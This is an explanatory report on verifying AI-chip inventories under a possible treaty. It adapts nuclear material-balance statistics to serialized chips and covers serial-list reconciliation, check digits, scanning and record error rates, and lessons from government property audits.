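# Testing for missing AI chips when every chip has a serial number

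## The nuclear accounting test and the balance of serialized chips

Chip accounting means keeping a register of AI chips, the specialised processors that companies use by the thousand to train large AI models, and periodically checking that the chips are where they should be. If each chip has a serial number, the register can list chips individually instead of giving a total. The main reason to want such a register is a possible treaty. States that agree to limit some kinds of AI development will need a way to detect diversion, the secret movement of chips to a site that no inspector visits.

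Accounting for AI chips is modeled on nuclear accounting. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that uranium and plutonium in civilian plants stay in peaceful use, and it treats accounting for the material as its most important measure. Its inspectors weigh and assay the material, but no instrument is perfect, so the records nearly always show some missing. They use a statistical test to decide when the missing amount is too large to blame on the instruments. With chips, inspectors count instead of weighing. The count may still not match the records, because chips burn out, operators throw them away, scanners misread labels and clerks make typing errors. The nuclear test assumes imprecise measurements, which is the wrong kind of error for a chip count.

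### The balance in kilograms

For accounting purposes a nuclear plant consists of one or more "material balance areas", zones where the operator can measure everything that crosses the boundary. At the end of each balance period the operator measures what is there and compares it with the books. The IAEA gives the equation in its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022 edition):

$$\text{MUF} = (P_B + X - Y) - P_E$$

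Here $P_B$ is the opening stock, $X$ the sum of increases such as receipts, $Y$ the sum of decreases such as shipments, and $P_E$ the closing stock. The bracket is the book inventory, the amount that should be present. MUF, or "material unaccounted for", is positive when the closing stock is smaller than the book inventory and negative when it is larger. A positive MUF does not prove theft. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) treats MUF as an estimate of how much might have been available for diversion.

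In a hypothetical example, a plant that makes uranium fuel starts the year with 2,000 kg of uranium, receives 10,000 kg, ships 9,500 kg, and finds 2,460 kg at the closing inventory. According to the books, it should have 2,500 kg, so the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 40 kg.

Whether 40 kg is a lot depends on sigma-MUF, the standard deviation of MUF that measurement error alone would produce. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF*, the theory page for a US software package for nuclear accounting, has the derivation. Each of the four terms carries a random error, which changes from one measurement to the next, and a systematic error, such as a badly calibrated scale, which stays put. For a measured amount $A$ with relative standard deviations $\delta_R$ and $\delta_S$, the variance is

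$$A^2(\delta_R^2 + \delta_S^2)$$

and the four variances add. One correction comes off the total: if nobody recalibrates the scale between the opening and closing inventories, its bias affects both and partly cancels. With 0.15% for both kinds of error, the receipts contribute 450 kg², the shipments 406, the opening stock 18 and the closing stock 27, less 22 for the shared bias. The sum is 879, and its square root is just under 30 kg. I.e. about 0.3% of the year's receipts, which is the relative uncertainty that the IAEA expects when a uranium fabrication plant closes its balance.

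In the significance test, inspectors assume that the true loss is zero and raise an alarm only if the observed MUF would then be improbable. In practice, they raise it when the balance exceeds $k$ times its standard deviation, with $k$ between 2 and 3, as Burr, Bonner and colleagues describe in *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*. At $k = 2$ the plant's threshold is 60 kg, so its MUF of 40 kg does not raise an alarm.

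Two probabilities describe how good such a test is. The false alarm probability is the chance of an alarm when the operator has diverted nothing. The IAEA's glossary gives 1% as an example and has inspectors fix the value before they run the test, to limit the number of false anomalies that they must investigate. The detection probability is the chance of an alarm when a stated amount really has gone. A diversion of $D$ kilograms moves the whole bell curve of possible MUF values to the right by $D$ and leaves its width alone, so for a threshold $T$

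$$\text{detection probability} = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{T - D}{\sigma_{\text{MUF}}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If 60 kg has gone and the threshold is 60 kg, the curve is centred exactly on the threshold and detection is a coin flip. Other choices of threshold for the same plant, with sigma-MUF rounded to 30 kg and a test for losses only, work out like this:

| Threshold | In kilograms | False alarm probability | Chance of catching a 60 kg diversion | Diversion caught 95% of the time |
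|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 sigma | 49 | 5% | 64% | 99 kg |
| 2 sigma | 60 | 2.3% | 50% | 109 kg |
| 2.33 sigma | 70 | 1% | 37% | 119 kg |
| 3 sigma | 90 | 0.1% | 16% | 139 kg |

The top right-hand figure, 99 kg, is the detection limit, the smallest diversion that the test detects with 95% probability when the false alarm probability is 5%. It is about 3.3 times sigma-MUF. The IAEA's intervals, zero plus or minus 2 or 3 sigma, also flag gains, which roughly doubles the false alarm probability. Only a smaller sigma improves both probabilities at once, because moving the threshold improves one and worsens the other. Sigma grows with the size of the plant, so a plant ten times as large with the same relative errors has a sigma-MUF of 300 kg and a detection limit near a tonne.

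### Why a bell curve is reasonable for weights

The usual argument for treating the measured balance as roughly Gaussian (bell-shaped) around the true one is the central limit theorem, which says that the sum of many independent errors tends towards a Gaussian whatever shape the single errors have. Burr and colleagues give this justification, since a year's balance combines a great many measurements. The standard error model assumes Gaussian errors from the start. Shoman (2024), in *MAPIT User's Guide*, writes each observed value as the true value times $(1 + r + s)$, where the random error $r$ is drawn afresh for each measurement and the systematic error $s$ stays fixed until the next calibration. Both errors come from Gaussian distributions centred on zero.

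The argument is stronger for $r$ than for $s$. A bad calibration contributes a single error, however many drums are weighed, and nearly half the variance in the example above is systematic. Sandia National Laboratories responds that even biases behave like random errors over long enough periods. That is reasonable for a long run of balances, but less clearly so for a single balance.

I worry more about the size of sigma than about the shape of the curve, because inspectors traditionally treat their estimate of sigma-MUF as the true value. Burr and colleagues cite a gamma-ray method for measuring uranium-235 whose random error was calculated from the physics to be from under 0.5% to about 1%, while comparisons of real measurements on drums of uranium oxide gave 2% to 4%. If the imaginary plant's true sigma were 60 kg instead of 30 kg, its 2-sigma threshold would actually be 1 sigma, and the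 false alarm probability would be 16% instead of 2.3%.

Work by Avenhaus and Jaech, summarised by Sandia National Laboratories, is relevant to whether to test a whole fleet of chips or each building separately. They found that when a loss is spread over several periods in an unknown pattern, the best test uses the total balance over all of them. Splitting the period, for example into monthly rather than quarterly balances, can lower the detection probability, and so can splitting a plant into smaller areas. Shorter periods and smaller areas do help to show when and where a loss happened, and the result does not cover abrupt losses.

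### Places that hold only countable items

According to Shoman's guide, "No measurement, except counting, is completely accurate". Some nuclear accounting areas hold only discrete items, such as the fuel assemblies at most reactors, and the operator there mostly counts and identifies them. The IAEA's glossary states that material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero in these item areas, and that any other value indicates a problem, such as an accounting mistake, that should be investigated. The rule dates from 2001 or earlier, since the U.S. Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for*, a short glossary entry, gives it in nearly the same words from the IAEA's 2001 edition.

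The 2008 handbook is a little less strict. It says that zero material unaccounted for (MUF) is "normally" expected at item facilities, and that calibration and error estimation should be unnecessary there, except for clerical errors. That exception is small for a reactor with a few hundred assemblies but may not be for an owner of a hundred thousand chips, and whether the zero rule holds at that scale is open to dispute.

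For plants that mix the two kinds of material, the handbook also recommends separate balance areas for feed storage, processing and finished products, partly so that the large stocks of countable items do not obscure the balance for the process. A chip owner could similarly put server halls and sealed stock in one area and the repair bench and scrap store in another. Most of the doubtful cases would then be in the second, smaller area.

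### The same balance for chips

For chips the equation keeps its form, with whole numbers in place of kilograms:

$$\text{inventory difference} = (C_0 + R - S - W) - C_1$$

$C_0$ is the number of chips at the last inventory, $R$ the chips received since, $S$ the chips shipped out, $W$ the claimed scrap (chips that the operator says have failed or been retired and destroyed), and $C_1$ the physical count, which is the number of serial numbers that inspectors read. The bracket is the length of the book list, which contains the serial numbers that should be present according to the records. The inventory difference is the chip version of MUF.

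As an illustration, suppose a data centre opens with 10,000 chips, receives 2,000, ships 500 and claims 240 as scrap. The book list then has 11,260 serials. Inspectors read 11,255, so the inventory difference is 5. They check again and find that the scanner misread the labels on 2 of those chips, which leaves 3 missing chips unexplained.

If the operator diverts 60 more chips and reports them as burnt out and destroyed, claimed scrap rises to 300, the book list shrinks to 11,200, and the physical count falls to 11,195. The inventory difference is still 5, so the balance looks no worse than before.

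The two quantities to test need different comparisons. Unexplained missing chips are serials on the book list that inspectors did not find, that no documented removal covers, and that remain after correction of reading errors. Their number should be compared with how often honest counts and records go wrong. Claimed scrap should be compared with how many chips should have failed. The zero rule does not help with scrap, because a data centre that reported no failures would be unusual. Nuclear accounting has the same weakness. Discarded material and accidental losses enter the books as decreases, and under the handbook, state inspectors should check separately that these figures are credible and stay within limits set in advance.

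Chip failure is only partly analogous to measurement error in uranium accounting. A dead chip that stays in its rack still has a serial number, so inspectors can count it. When a dead chip leaves with proof, meaning evidence the inspectors trust that the chip with that serial number was destroyed, the book list and the count both fall by one. In both cases, the number of failures does not affect the balance, however unpredictable it is.

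The remaining uncertainty comes from chips that left without proof. Suppose, again as an illustration, that a fleet normally loses about 200 chips a year to failure, with a standard deviation of 14. If the operator gives only a total, an inspector has to judge it against that range, and ordinary variation could hide a couple of dozen diverted chips. If the operator proves 150 of the removals, only about 50 are in doubt, and their standard deviation is about 7 if chips fail independently. If the operator proves every removal, failures add no uncertainty to the account, even in a year with 400 of them.

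Proof that a chip was destroyed has to tie its serial number to the right piece of silicon, because an operator could melt a cheap or broken chip and report it under a good chip's number. Inspecting the remains is one way to get that proof.

### Who has proposed chip accounts

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives the fullest early description of chip accounts, with most parts borrowed from nuclear inspection. Under the hypothetical agreement in its Appendix G, states ensure that every cutting-edge AI chip on their territory has a unique identifier, and they report the identifiers and locations to an international organisation. They keep data-centre chips in declared factories, data centres, storage sites and destruction facilities, or in time-limited transit between them. Inspectors name a random sample of the identifiers a site should hold,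 the operator gives them access to those chips, and they check that the chips are there, a procedure Baker takes from Shavit. Because an operator could falsely report chips as melted, Baker suggests either inspecting the destruction facility or requiring a storage period before destruction, so that the chips are obsolete by the time anyone could divert them. Baker offers the scheme as evidence that reliable chip accounts are possible, and explicitly not as a policy proposal. Three works from 2025 also proposed chip accounts, one by Baker and co-authors, one by Scher and Thiergart, and one from Oxford.

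Baker's appendices do contain some statistics, but no significance test for the balance and no false alarm probability. Appendix H has a formula for the number of chips to examine:

$$n = F \cdot \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1 - M/N)}$$

where $F$ is the number of times a year that inspectors repeat the exercise, $p$ the detection probability they want, $M$ the number of chips that makes a serious violation, and $N$ the number of chips in the world. With a deliberately high $N$ of 2.5 billion, $M$ between 10,000 and 100,000, and a 90% detection probability, Baker gets roughly 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year.

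The formula gives the chance that the sample includes at least one diverted chip, assuming that any absent chip has been diverted. Nuclear inspectors make the same simplification when they assume that yes-or-no checks have an error rate of zero. This assumption is common, according to the IAEA's glossary, though some of their sample-size calculations allow for errors.

The simplification causes a problem for chips. Suppose one serial number in 10,000 is missing for an innocent reason, such as an unreported failure or a database error (an illustration, not a measured rate). A sample of 580,000 would then include about 58 innocent absences. If somebody had also diverted 10,000 chips, the sample would include two or three of them, for a total of about 60 missing chips. To tell whether any chips had been diverted, inspectors would need to know how many innocent absences to expect and how much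 that number varies.

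## Comparing serial lists: misread, duplicate and substituted numbers

Some chips look missing at an inventory only because somebody recorded the wrong serial number. By comparing two lists of serial numbers instead of two totals, inspectors will find most of these mistakes, as well as diversions that the totals hide. Both lists have to cover the same kind of object, though, which takes some care with AI chips.

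### What counts as one chip

An AI chip begins as a die, a rectangle of silicon cut from a wafer. Manufacturers mount one or more dice in a package, fix packages to a board, slide boards into a server tray and stack the trays in a rack. Switching from one of these units to another can double or halve a total even though nothing has moved.

NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, has twice changed whether it counts packages or dice when naming its racks. Its Blackwell rack is called the NVL72 because it holds 72 GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip that most AI developers use), each a package containing two dice. In 2025 the company announced that the rack for its next generation, Rubin, would be called the NVL144. Rubin packages would also contain two dice, but NVIDIA would now count the dice. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Lays Out Two-Year AI Roadmap With Beast Rubin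 GPU, Vera CPU*, chief executive Jensen Huang apologised on stage for the confusion. A year later the company went back to counting packages, and the Rubin rack became the NVL72, as reported in HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils Vera Rubin Platform And Groq 3 Integration* (2026).

NVIDIA now describes a 100-megawatt data centre as holding 40,000 Rubin GPUs, which contain 80,000 dice. If the book list recorded dice and the inspectors counted packages, the inventory difference would be 40,000 even if no chips were missing.

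A treaty could use any of these units, but the choice affects what can disappear unnoticed. For example, a rack with an empty slot still counts as one rack. Dice do the computing, so they are closer to what a treaty would want to limit, but an inspector cannot see a die inside a finished package or read a number from it. The board is probably the most practical entry for a book list, because a technician can remove one and carry it away, and because NVIDIA assigns serial numbers to boards.

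Even a list of boards can give the wrong number of GPUs. NVIDIA warns in its manual for nvidia-smi, a command-line program that queries the GPUs in a computer, that several GPUs on one board may share a serial number. A list of distinct serials would then be too short. Software can also make a list of devices too long, because NVIDIA's MIG feature divides one GPU into several smaller virtual devices, each with its own index. nvidia-smi also omits GPUs that the driver has excluded unless the user requests them with a separate option. The safest book entry therefore contains the board's serial, an identifier for each GPU on the board, the number of dice per GPU, and the location.

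### Where a chip's identity is held

The printed label is the simplest source for a chip's serial number. According to a guide by NVIDIA (2023), every NVIDIA GPU has a visible sticker with the serial number and a barcode, although the sticker's position varies by model. An inspector can read it without powering the board, so this works for boxed or dead boards. If the board is in a running server, somebody may have to shut the machine down and open it first.

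The same serial number is stored in the GPU's firmware, the software built into the device. Inspectors can read it with nvidia-smi or through the small management computer that many servers have for remote maintenance. NVIDIA's guide covers the management pages of Dell, HPE and Lenovo servers, but NVIDIA warns in it that some servers have no such computer and that some of these computers cannot list GPU serials. Software can also report a UUID, which NVIDIA describes as globally unique and unchangeable. The UUID does not appear on any label.

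Reading serial numbers from firmware avoids misreadings, but it can produce false duplicates. NVIDIA's sample output shows the same 13-digit serial for a large baseboard and a GPU. The number may be only a placeholder, but if real machines did this, a program that collected every "SerialNumber" field would count them as duplicates. A more serious weakness is that the output comes from the operator's own computer, so a dishonest operator could alter the software that prints it to match the book list.

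A cryptographic device key would be harder to fake. The manufacturer stores a secret number inside the chip and gives inspectors a matching public key. The inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the secret, and the inspector checks the signature against the public key. Somebody who has only the sticker cannot produce the signature. A dead chip cannot sign anything, so the method does not help with scrap. A chip that has left the building could still sign if the operator forwarded the inspector's random number to it over a network. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, discuss hardware that reports a chip's location, which would address the forwarding problem. They think it could let owners show cheaply that they still have their chips, but it would need protection against tampering by attackers,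 possibly including states.

Uranium hexafluoride travels in large steel cylinders, and transport standards require each to have a metal nameplate with the owner and a serial number. The industry had no standard format for that number when the World Nuclear Transport Institute's *UF6 Cylinder Numbering* (2026) proposed a single global identifier. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, some owners use the nameplate number and others make up their own, and some labels are not permanently attached. Nuclear inspectors have to find and identify the cylinders by hand, and they lose time resolving reading and transcription errors. Chips have less of this problem because one company numbers a large share of them, but a register that covers several manufacturers should also record the maker's name, in case two of them issue the same number.

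### Matching the lists

Suppose the inspectors have a book list and a file of readings, each with a serial number and the place where they took it. They can compare the two as follows:

1. Set aside readings without a usable number, such as blanks, and read those chips again.
2. Remove duplicates, so that each serial appears once, but keep a note of every place where it turned up.
3. Cross off each serial that appears in exactly the same form on both lists.
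4. Compare the leftover readings with the leftover book entries, and pair those that differ by one digit or by a swap of two neighbouring digits. Go back to the chip and read it again.
5. List the book entries that are still unmatched as missing, and the readings that are still unmatched as surplus.

In this invented example, the book list has five chips, A to E. Somebody has diverted B, the scanner misreads C as a number not on the list, and an inspector scans D twice.

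| Chip | Serial on the book list | What happened | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 482018 | Read correctly | 482018 |
| B | 482026 | Diverted | None |
| C | 482034 | Misread | 482084 |
| D | 482042 | Scanned twice | 482042, 482042 |
| E | 482059 | Read correctly | 482059 |

There are five entries and five readings, so the inventory difference is zero, but the serials do not all match. The inspectors remove the second reading of D and find that A, D and E match, B and C are missing, and 482084 is surplus. That number differs from C's serial in one digit and from B's in two, so the inspectors go back to where they scanned it and check the label again. The chip is C, which leaves only B missing.

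The general relation is

$$\text{book total} - \text{number of readings} = \text{missing} - \text{surplus} - \text{repeats}$$

which in the example is $5 - 5 = 2 - 1 - 1$. A total can therefore come out at zero with any number of chips missing, as long as surplus numbers and repeated scans make up for them.

A near match should prompt inspectors to recheck the chip, but it should not settle the discrepancy by itself. If inspectors accepted near matches without looking, an operator could divert a chip and leave a worthless board whose label was one digit off. Near matches also happen by chance when serials are close together. For example, if 10,000 chips are numbered consecutively so that only the last four digits differ, each number has 36 others in the block that differ from it in a single digit. If 50 serials are missing and an unrelated surplus number from the same block turns up, the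 chance that it is one digit away from at least one of them is about 17%. If the books also put chip C in the slot where the inspectors read 482084, the match is much more convincing than the digits alone would make it.

A surplus serial with no near match may belong to a chip whose arrival nobody recorded, or to one the operator never declared.

### What each error does to the total and to the lists

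A cloned label is a copy of a genuine label on a different object. A board swap is similar, except that a real board replaces another and is given its serial number. This can happen in a careless repair, when a technician fits a replacement but keeps the old database entry and sticker. It can also hide a diversion, if the replacement is an older or broken board.

| Error | Effect on the number of readings | Result of comparing the lists |
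|---|---|---|
| Misread as a number not on the books | None | One missing, one surplus |
| Misread as the serial of another chip that is present | None | One missing, one repeat |
| Double scan | One too many | One repeat, at one location |
| Cloned label, with the original chip still present | One too many | One repeat, at two locations |
| Cloned label, with the original chip diverted | None | Lists agree |
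| Board swapped under one number | None | Lists agree |

Inspectors can use location to tell a double scan from a clone. If the same serial number appears twice in one slot, someone scanned the chip twice. If it appears in two buildings, either two objects have the same number or the operator moved a chip during the count, and inspectors should check both places at the same time before deleting either reading. The firmware of some NVIDIA systems reports the chassis serial number and tray position, so inspectors don't always have to rely on their notes for the location.

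Comparing serial lists cannot reveal a missing chip if the lists still match. U.S. prosecutors allege that smugglers relied on this. According to *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025, and the defendants had many of them shipped on to China. For an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025, they allegedly set out thousands of non-working replicas in a warehouse. Before a later inspection by the U.S. Department of Commerce, two men allegedly used a hair dryer to remove and attach serial number stickers on the replicas and their boxes, while surveillance cameras recorded them. The defendants are presumed innocent.

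Whatever the court decides, the method would defeat an inspector who only scanned stickers. Perfect scanning would make it harder to detect, since every forged label would match its book entry. Inspectors would catch a replica that does not work as soon as they switched it on and tried to read its firmware serial. A working board with another board's sticker would pass a sticker check, but its firmware serial would not match the label. If the operator had also changed the firmware serial, inspectors could request a signature from the device key, or compare the UUID if the manufacturer had reported the serial and UUID together when it sold the board. These checks take longer than a scan, so inspectors would probably do them on a random sample.

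### Check digits

A check digit is an extra digit computed from the others, so that most misreadings produce an invalid number. The Luhn scheme, which credit card numbers use, doubles every second digit, moving left from the one next to the check digit, and subtracts 9 from any result above 9. The number is valid if these results and the remaining digits, including the check digit, add up to a multiple of 10.

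The invented serials above all end in a Luhn check digit, so the Luhn sum of a valid serial is a multiple of 10. Chip C's serial, 482034, gives 4 + 6 + 0 + 4 + 8 + 8 = 30. The misread serial, 482084, gives 31 because the doubled 8 becomes 16, whose digits add to 7, so the scanner could reject it immediately.

The scheme catches every error in a single digit. A wrong digit in an undoubled position changes the sum by 1 to 9, which is never a multiple of 10. In a doubled position, the digits 0 to 9 become 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, which are all different, so the same argument applies.

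The scheme also catches almost all swaps of neighbouring digits. A swap goes undetected only if the doubling step adds the same amount to both digits, ignoring multiples of 10. For the digits 0 to 9, the amounts are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 0. Only 0 and 9 match, so the only swap the scheme misses is 09 read as 90, or the reverse. A reading with many wrong digits passes about one time in ten.

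Check digits matter because a misread serial can match another chip's. Manufacturers don't assign serials at random. In one of NVIDIA's sample listings of three GPUs, two of the serials share their first nine digits. If 10,000 serials were spread at random among the ten trillion possible 13-digit numbers, a random wrong number would match one of them about once in a billion tries. In the extreme case of 10,000 consecutive serials, 4 in 13 single-digit misreadings (31%) would be in the last four digits, and each would produce another serial on the list. The result would look like a repeat plus a missing chip, without the surplus number that makes a misreading easy to recognise. If the last digit were a Luhn check digit, no single-digit misreading would match another valid serial.

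NVIDIA's serials do not seem to include a check digit. The company's guide prints six different sample serials, and five of them fail the Luhn test, about as many as would fail by chance. The samples may be invented, though, and NVIDIA may use some other check. A register could still add its own check digit to the labels it issues. This would catch only accidental errors, since a forger who copies a label copies the check digit too.

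### How often readings go wrong

The *DataMatrix and PDF417 Data Integrity Test*, done by Ohio University's Center for Automatic Identification for a US Army project, measured how often scanners misread barcodes in a laboratory. Robots loaded the labels, some on flat surfaces and some on curved ones, onto scanning stations, which read each of 1,080 labels per barcode type 288 times. The scanners decoded over 94 million characters in total, with no errors in Data Matrix or PDF417, two types of two-dimensional barcode, and 11 errors in Code 39, an older design made of parallel bars. The laboratory gives one error in 10.5 million characters as the worst plausible rate for the two error-free types, because at that rate there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no errors in the 31 million or more characters read for each type.

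In Ohio University's *Code 16K and Code 49 Data Integrity Test*, the same laboratory put labels on shapes that hospitals use, such as wristbands and test tubes, and decoded 69 million characters. It found 23 errors, 21 of them in UPC-A, the barcode on groceries. Code 128, which many hospitals use, had one error, and the laboratory estimated its error rate at between one in 2.8 million characters and one in 37 million.

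Barcodes were misread more often in a hospital than in Ohio University's laboratory. In Clinical Chemistry's *Patient Misidentifications Caused By Errors in Standard Bar Code Technology* (2010), an interview about a study at Emory University, laboratory scientist Charles Hawker said that about one in 84,000 Code 128 barcodes there was misread, a rate he called shocking. He compared it with an expected rate of one in 2.8 million to 37 million barcodes. Those are Ohio University's two limits, but they are per character, not per barcode, so the gap is smaller than he suggested. With ten characters per barcode, for example, the laboratory range becomes one misread barcode in 280,000 to 3.7 million, and the hospital's rate would still be at least three times higher. Corinne Fantz, a co-author of the study, said that the rates were more than 10 to 15 times higher than the accepted estimates.

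Typing is much less reliable than scanning. Fantz cited an estimate of one wrong character in 300, which means that about 4% of typed 13-digit serials contain an error. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023), a meta-analysis of papers published between 1978 and 2008, gives lower rates, counted per field (one entry on a form). The error rate was 0.29% when one person typed the data and 0.14% when two people typed them independently and somebody resolved the differences. It was 0.74% for optical scanning of forms, where software reads the marks or writing on a page. Rates for single typing ranged from 0.04% to 6.5% across studies, and Garza and colleagues note that different ways of counting can change a rate by a factor of two or more. Many fields on a medical form are shorter than a serial number, so these rates may be too low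 for serials.

The right-hand column below illustrates each measured or estimated rate by applying it to 10,000 chips with 13-digit serials. Where the study did not count characters, a serial counts as one field or one scan.

| Method | Source | Rate | Wrong readings per 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Matrix barcode, laboratory | Ohio University | At worst 1 character in 10.5 million | At most 0.01 |
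| Code 128 barcode, laboratory | Ohio University | 1 character in 2.8 to 37 million | 0.004 to 0.05 |
| Code 128 barcode, hospital | Clinical Chemistry | About 1 in 84,000 | 0.1 |
| Typed by two people | Garza and colleagues | 0.14% of fields | 14 |
| Typed by one person | Garza and colleagues | 0.29% of fields | 29 |
| Optical scanning of forms | Garza and colleagues | 0.74% of fields | 74 |
| Typed, estimate per character | Clinical Chemistry | 1 character in 300 | About 425 |

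If the typed serials ended in a Luhn check digit, the check would catch nearly all of the 425 errors. Assuming errors occur independently in each digit, only about 8 serials would have two or more wrong digits, and about one of those would pass. The rest would have a single wrong digit, which the check always catches.

None of these studies scanned labels on chips, and a data centre could do better or worse than a hospital. *Prevention of Misidentifications*, a chapter on errors in hospitals, gives barcode error rates ranging from one character in 15,000 to one in 36 trillion. At the highest rate, scanning 10,000 chips would produce about 9 misreadings.

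RFID tags, which answer a radio signal, are another option. Fantz recommended them for hospitals. Hawker objected that 15 to 30 cents per tag was too expensive for blood samples, but that price would hardly matter for an AI chip. Neither gave an error rate. A radio reader could plausibly make different mistakes from a barcode scanner, such as missing a tag behind metal or picking one up from the next rack. A tag that somebody can peel off has the same weakness as a sticker.

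The errors at Emory came from worn print heads, which left white streaks parallel to the bars. The streaks narrowed some bars, so the barcode encoded a different number. Some scanners detected the damage, and one brand made no substitutions at all, but others returned the wrong number. Scanning such a label again with the same scanner may well give the same wrong number. One bad printer can also spoil a whole batch of labels, so misreadings may come in clusters. Reading the firmware serial or the digits printed next to the barcode is a better second check than another scan.

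## How often inventory records are wrong

An inspector can read a chip's serial number correctly and still find no match in the inventory records, because the entry may be late, wrong or missing. Inspectors can settle most misreadings by checking the chip again. Errors in the records are harder to resolve, because the chip may be in another building or may no longer exist.

### What each mistake does to the balance

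A positive inventory difference looks like a loss. Some recording mistakes cause a positive difference in one period and a negative one in the next, because each period opens with the chips that inspectors last counted. Suppose a board is scrapped on 28 December, inspectors take inventory on 31 December, and a clerk records the scrapping on 5 January. The December book list still includes the board, so the difference is +1. The next period opens with a count that excludes the board, but the clerk subtracts it anyway, so the next difference is −1. If the clerk never records the scrapping, the December difference is still +1, but nothing offsets it later.

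| Mistake | Inventory difference now | Difference at the next inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Late entry of a receipt | −1 | +1 |
| Late entry of a shipment or scrap | +1 | −1 |
| Scrap never entered | +1 | 0 |
| Chip booked at two sites during a transfer | +1 at the sending site | −1 there, once the sender enters the shipment |
| Repaired board returns under a new serial, books unchanged | 0, with one serial missing and one surplus | 0 |
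| Wrong digit typed into the book list | 0, with one serial missing and one surplus | 0 |
| Chip overlooked at the count | +1 | −1 |

The zeros in the last column depend on starting each period's book list from the count. If the owner carries the list forward without correcting it, a board that someone scrapped without recording it will show up as missing at every later inventory, and inspectors need to count it only once.

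A transfer can also leave a chip on neither site's list while it travels, if the sender removes it from its books before the receiver adds it. Both sites' records then match the chips they hold, and no inspector is looking for the chip in transit. A register can prevent this by keeping an "in transit" list. Nuclear accounting has routines for such cases. The IAEA handbook treats differences between shipper and receiver, and corrections to earlier reports, as standard parts of the system.

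Correcting inventory records also introduces errors. In a 1960 study at a US government supply facility, Rinehart attributed about 80% of discrepancies to the procedures for correcting discrepancies, according to *Inventory record inaccuracy in grocery retailing* (Rekik, Oliva and colleagues, 2025). With chips, this would probably happen when a clerk writes off a board that inspectors overlooked and the board later turns up as surplus. Flagging a missing serial number would be safer than deleting it.

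Late entries are probably the most common mistake. The imaginary data centre from the first section received 2,000 chips in a year, shipped 500 and scrapped 240. If clerks take ten days to enter each movement and movements are spread evenly over the year, about 55 receipts and 20 removals will be waiting on the day of the inventory. The difference would be −35, a surplus large enough to hide 35 diverted chips in the totals. Comparing serial numbers would show the 20 missing chips and the 55 surplus ones separately, and the paperwork should explain both. The owner could also stop all movements for the inventory, or date each entry by when the chip moved instead of when the clerk typed it.

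### Weapons, laptops and missiles

Published error rates for AI chip inventories are scarce. The closest evidence comes from US government audits of weapons and computers, which also have serial numbers and are supposed to be guarded.

In 2002 auditors at the US Justice Department reported that five of its agencies could not account for 775 weapons and 400 laptops, according to Government Executive's *Hundreds of weapons, laptops missing from Justice Department* (2002). Of these, 751 weapons belonged to the FBI or the immigration service, and 317 laptops belonged to the FBI.

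*The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Control over Weapons and Laptop Computers* (2007), by the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, followed up on the office's 2002 audit. The earlier audit covered 28 months, in which the FBI reported 354 weapons (142 of them training weapons that could not fire) and 317 laptops lost or stolen. In the next 44 months it reported 160 of each, so the monthly rate fell from 12.6 weapons and 11.3 laptops to 3.6 of each.

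An inspector needs the loss rate per item instead, which can be estimated from the stock figures. At the end of 2005 the FBI had 52,263 weapons and 26,166 laptops. If those numbers had been constant for the 44 months, the annual loss would be about 8 weapons and 17 laptops per 10,000. But the 2002 audit had listed only about 10,000 laptops, and using the average of the two stocks raises the annual laptop rate to about 24 per 10,000. In the earlier period it was about 136 per 10,000, so the rate per laptop fell by a larger proportion than the monthly figure did.

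These figures include theft. Without the 94 stolen weapons, the weapon rate drops to about 3.4 per 10,000. Without the 44 stolen laptops, the laptop rate drops to 12 per 10,000 on the constant-stock calculation. FBI records did not show how any of the other 116 laptops went missing.

Several of the mistakes in the table above occurred at the FBI:

- Of the 160 weapons, 43 had disappeared before the 44 months began. The FBI wanted the auditors to leave them out, but the auditors kept them because the FBI had only recorded the losses later.
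- The FBI found out that 62 of the laptops were missing only when it did its two-yearly inventories.
- Among the FBI's full property records, 39 weapons and 92 laptops had no serial number at all. That is 7 and 35 per 10,000 records, and no reading can match any of them.

Before 2002 the FBI had repeatedly failed to complete its inventories, so some of the 317 laptops may have been gone for years before anyone noticed. The first inventory under a chip treaty could likewise uncover years of old mistakes at once. An inspector who counted them all as one year's errors would set the expected error rate far too high for later years.

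An operator's own loss reports are also a poor basis for estimating the rate. The FBI reported 106 lost or stolen weapons and 97 laptops to the Justice Department for a period in which auditors found that 160 of each had been lost or stolen. An estimate based on the FBI's reports would have been at least a third too low.

The most sensitive weapons that the United States has sent to Ukraine, such as night vision devices and Javelin and Stinger missiles, fall under a programme that in peacetime requires US staff to check every serial number within 90 days of arrival and once a year after that. In June 2023 these checks were overdue for 59% of the items by value ($1.005 billion out of $1.699 billion), according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024). An overdue item was not necessarily missing, and the evaluators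 did not investigate diversion, so the 59% cannot be used as a loss rate.

The evaluators' smaller findings are more relevant to chips. They sampled 174 items that staff had added to the database between October 2022 and February 2023. Staff had entered 144 of them 4 to 27 days after the handover to Ukraine, and the other 30 had no handover date. For 14 items, someone had scanned the serial but the scan had not reached the database. For 73 items, the software had calculated the wrong date for the next check.

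Outside the sample, officials described errors that could easily occur in a chip register. American missiles that another country passed on to Ukraine could remain on that country's list. Ukrainian forces reported how many missiles they had fired but left out the serial numbers, so the database still listed thousands of fired missiles as active. A chip operator who reported only the number of chips scrapped would cause the same problem. Reports on 44 lost or destroyed night vision devices arrived an average of 246 days after the loss.

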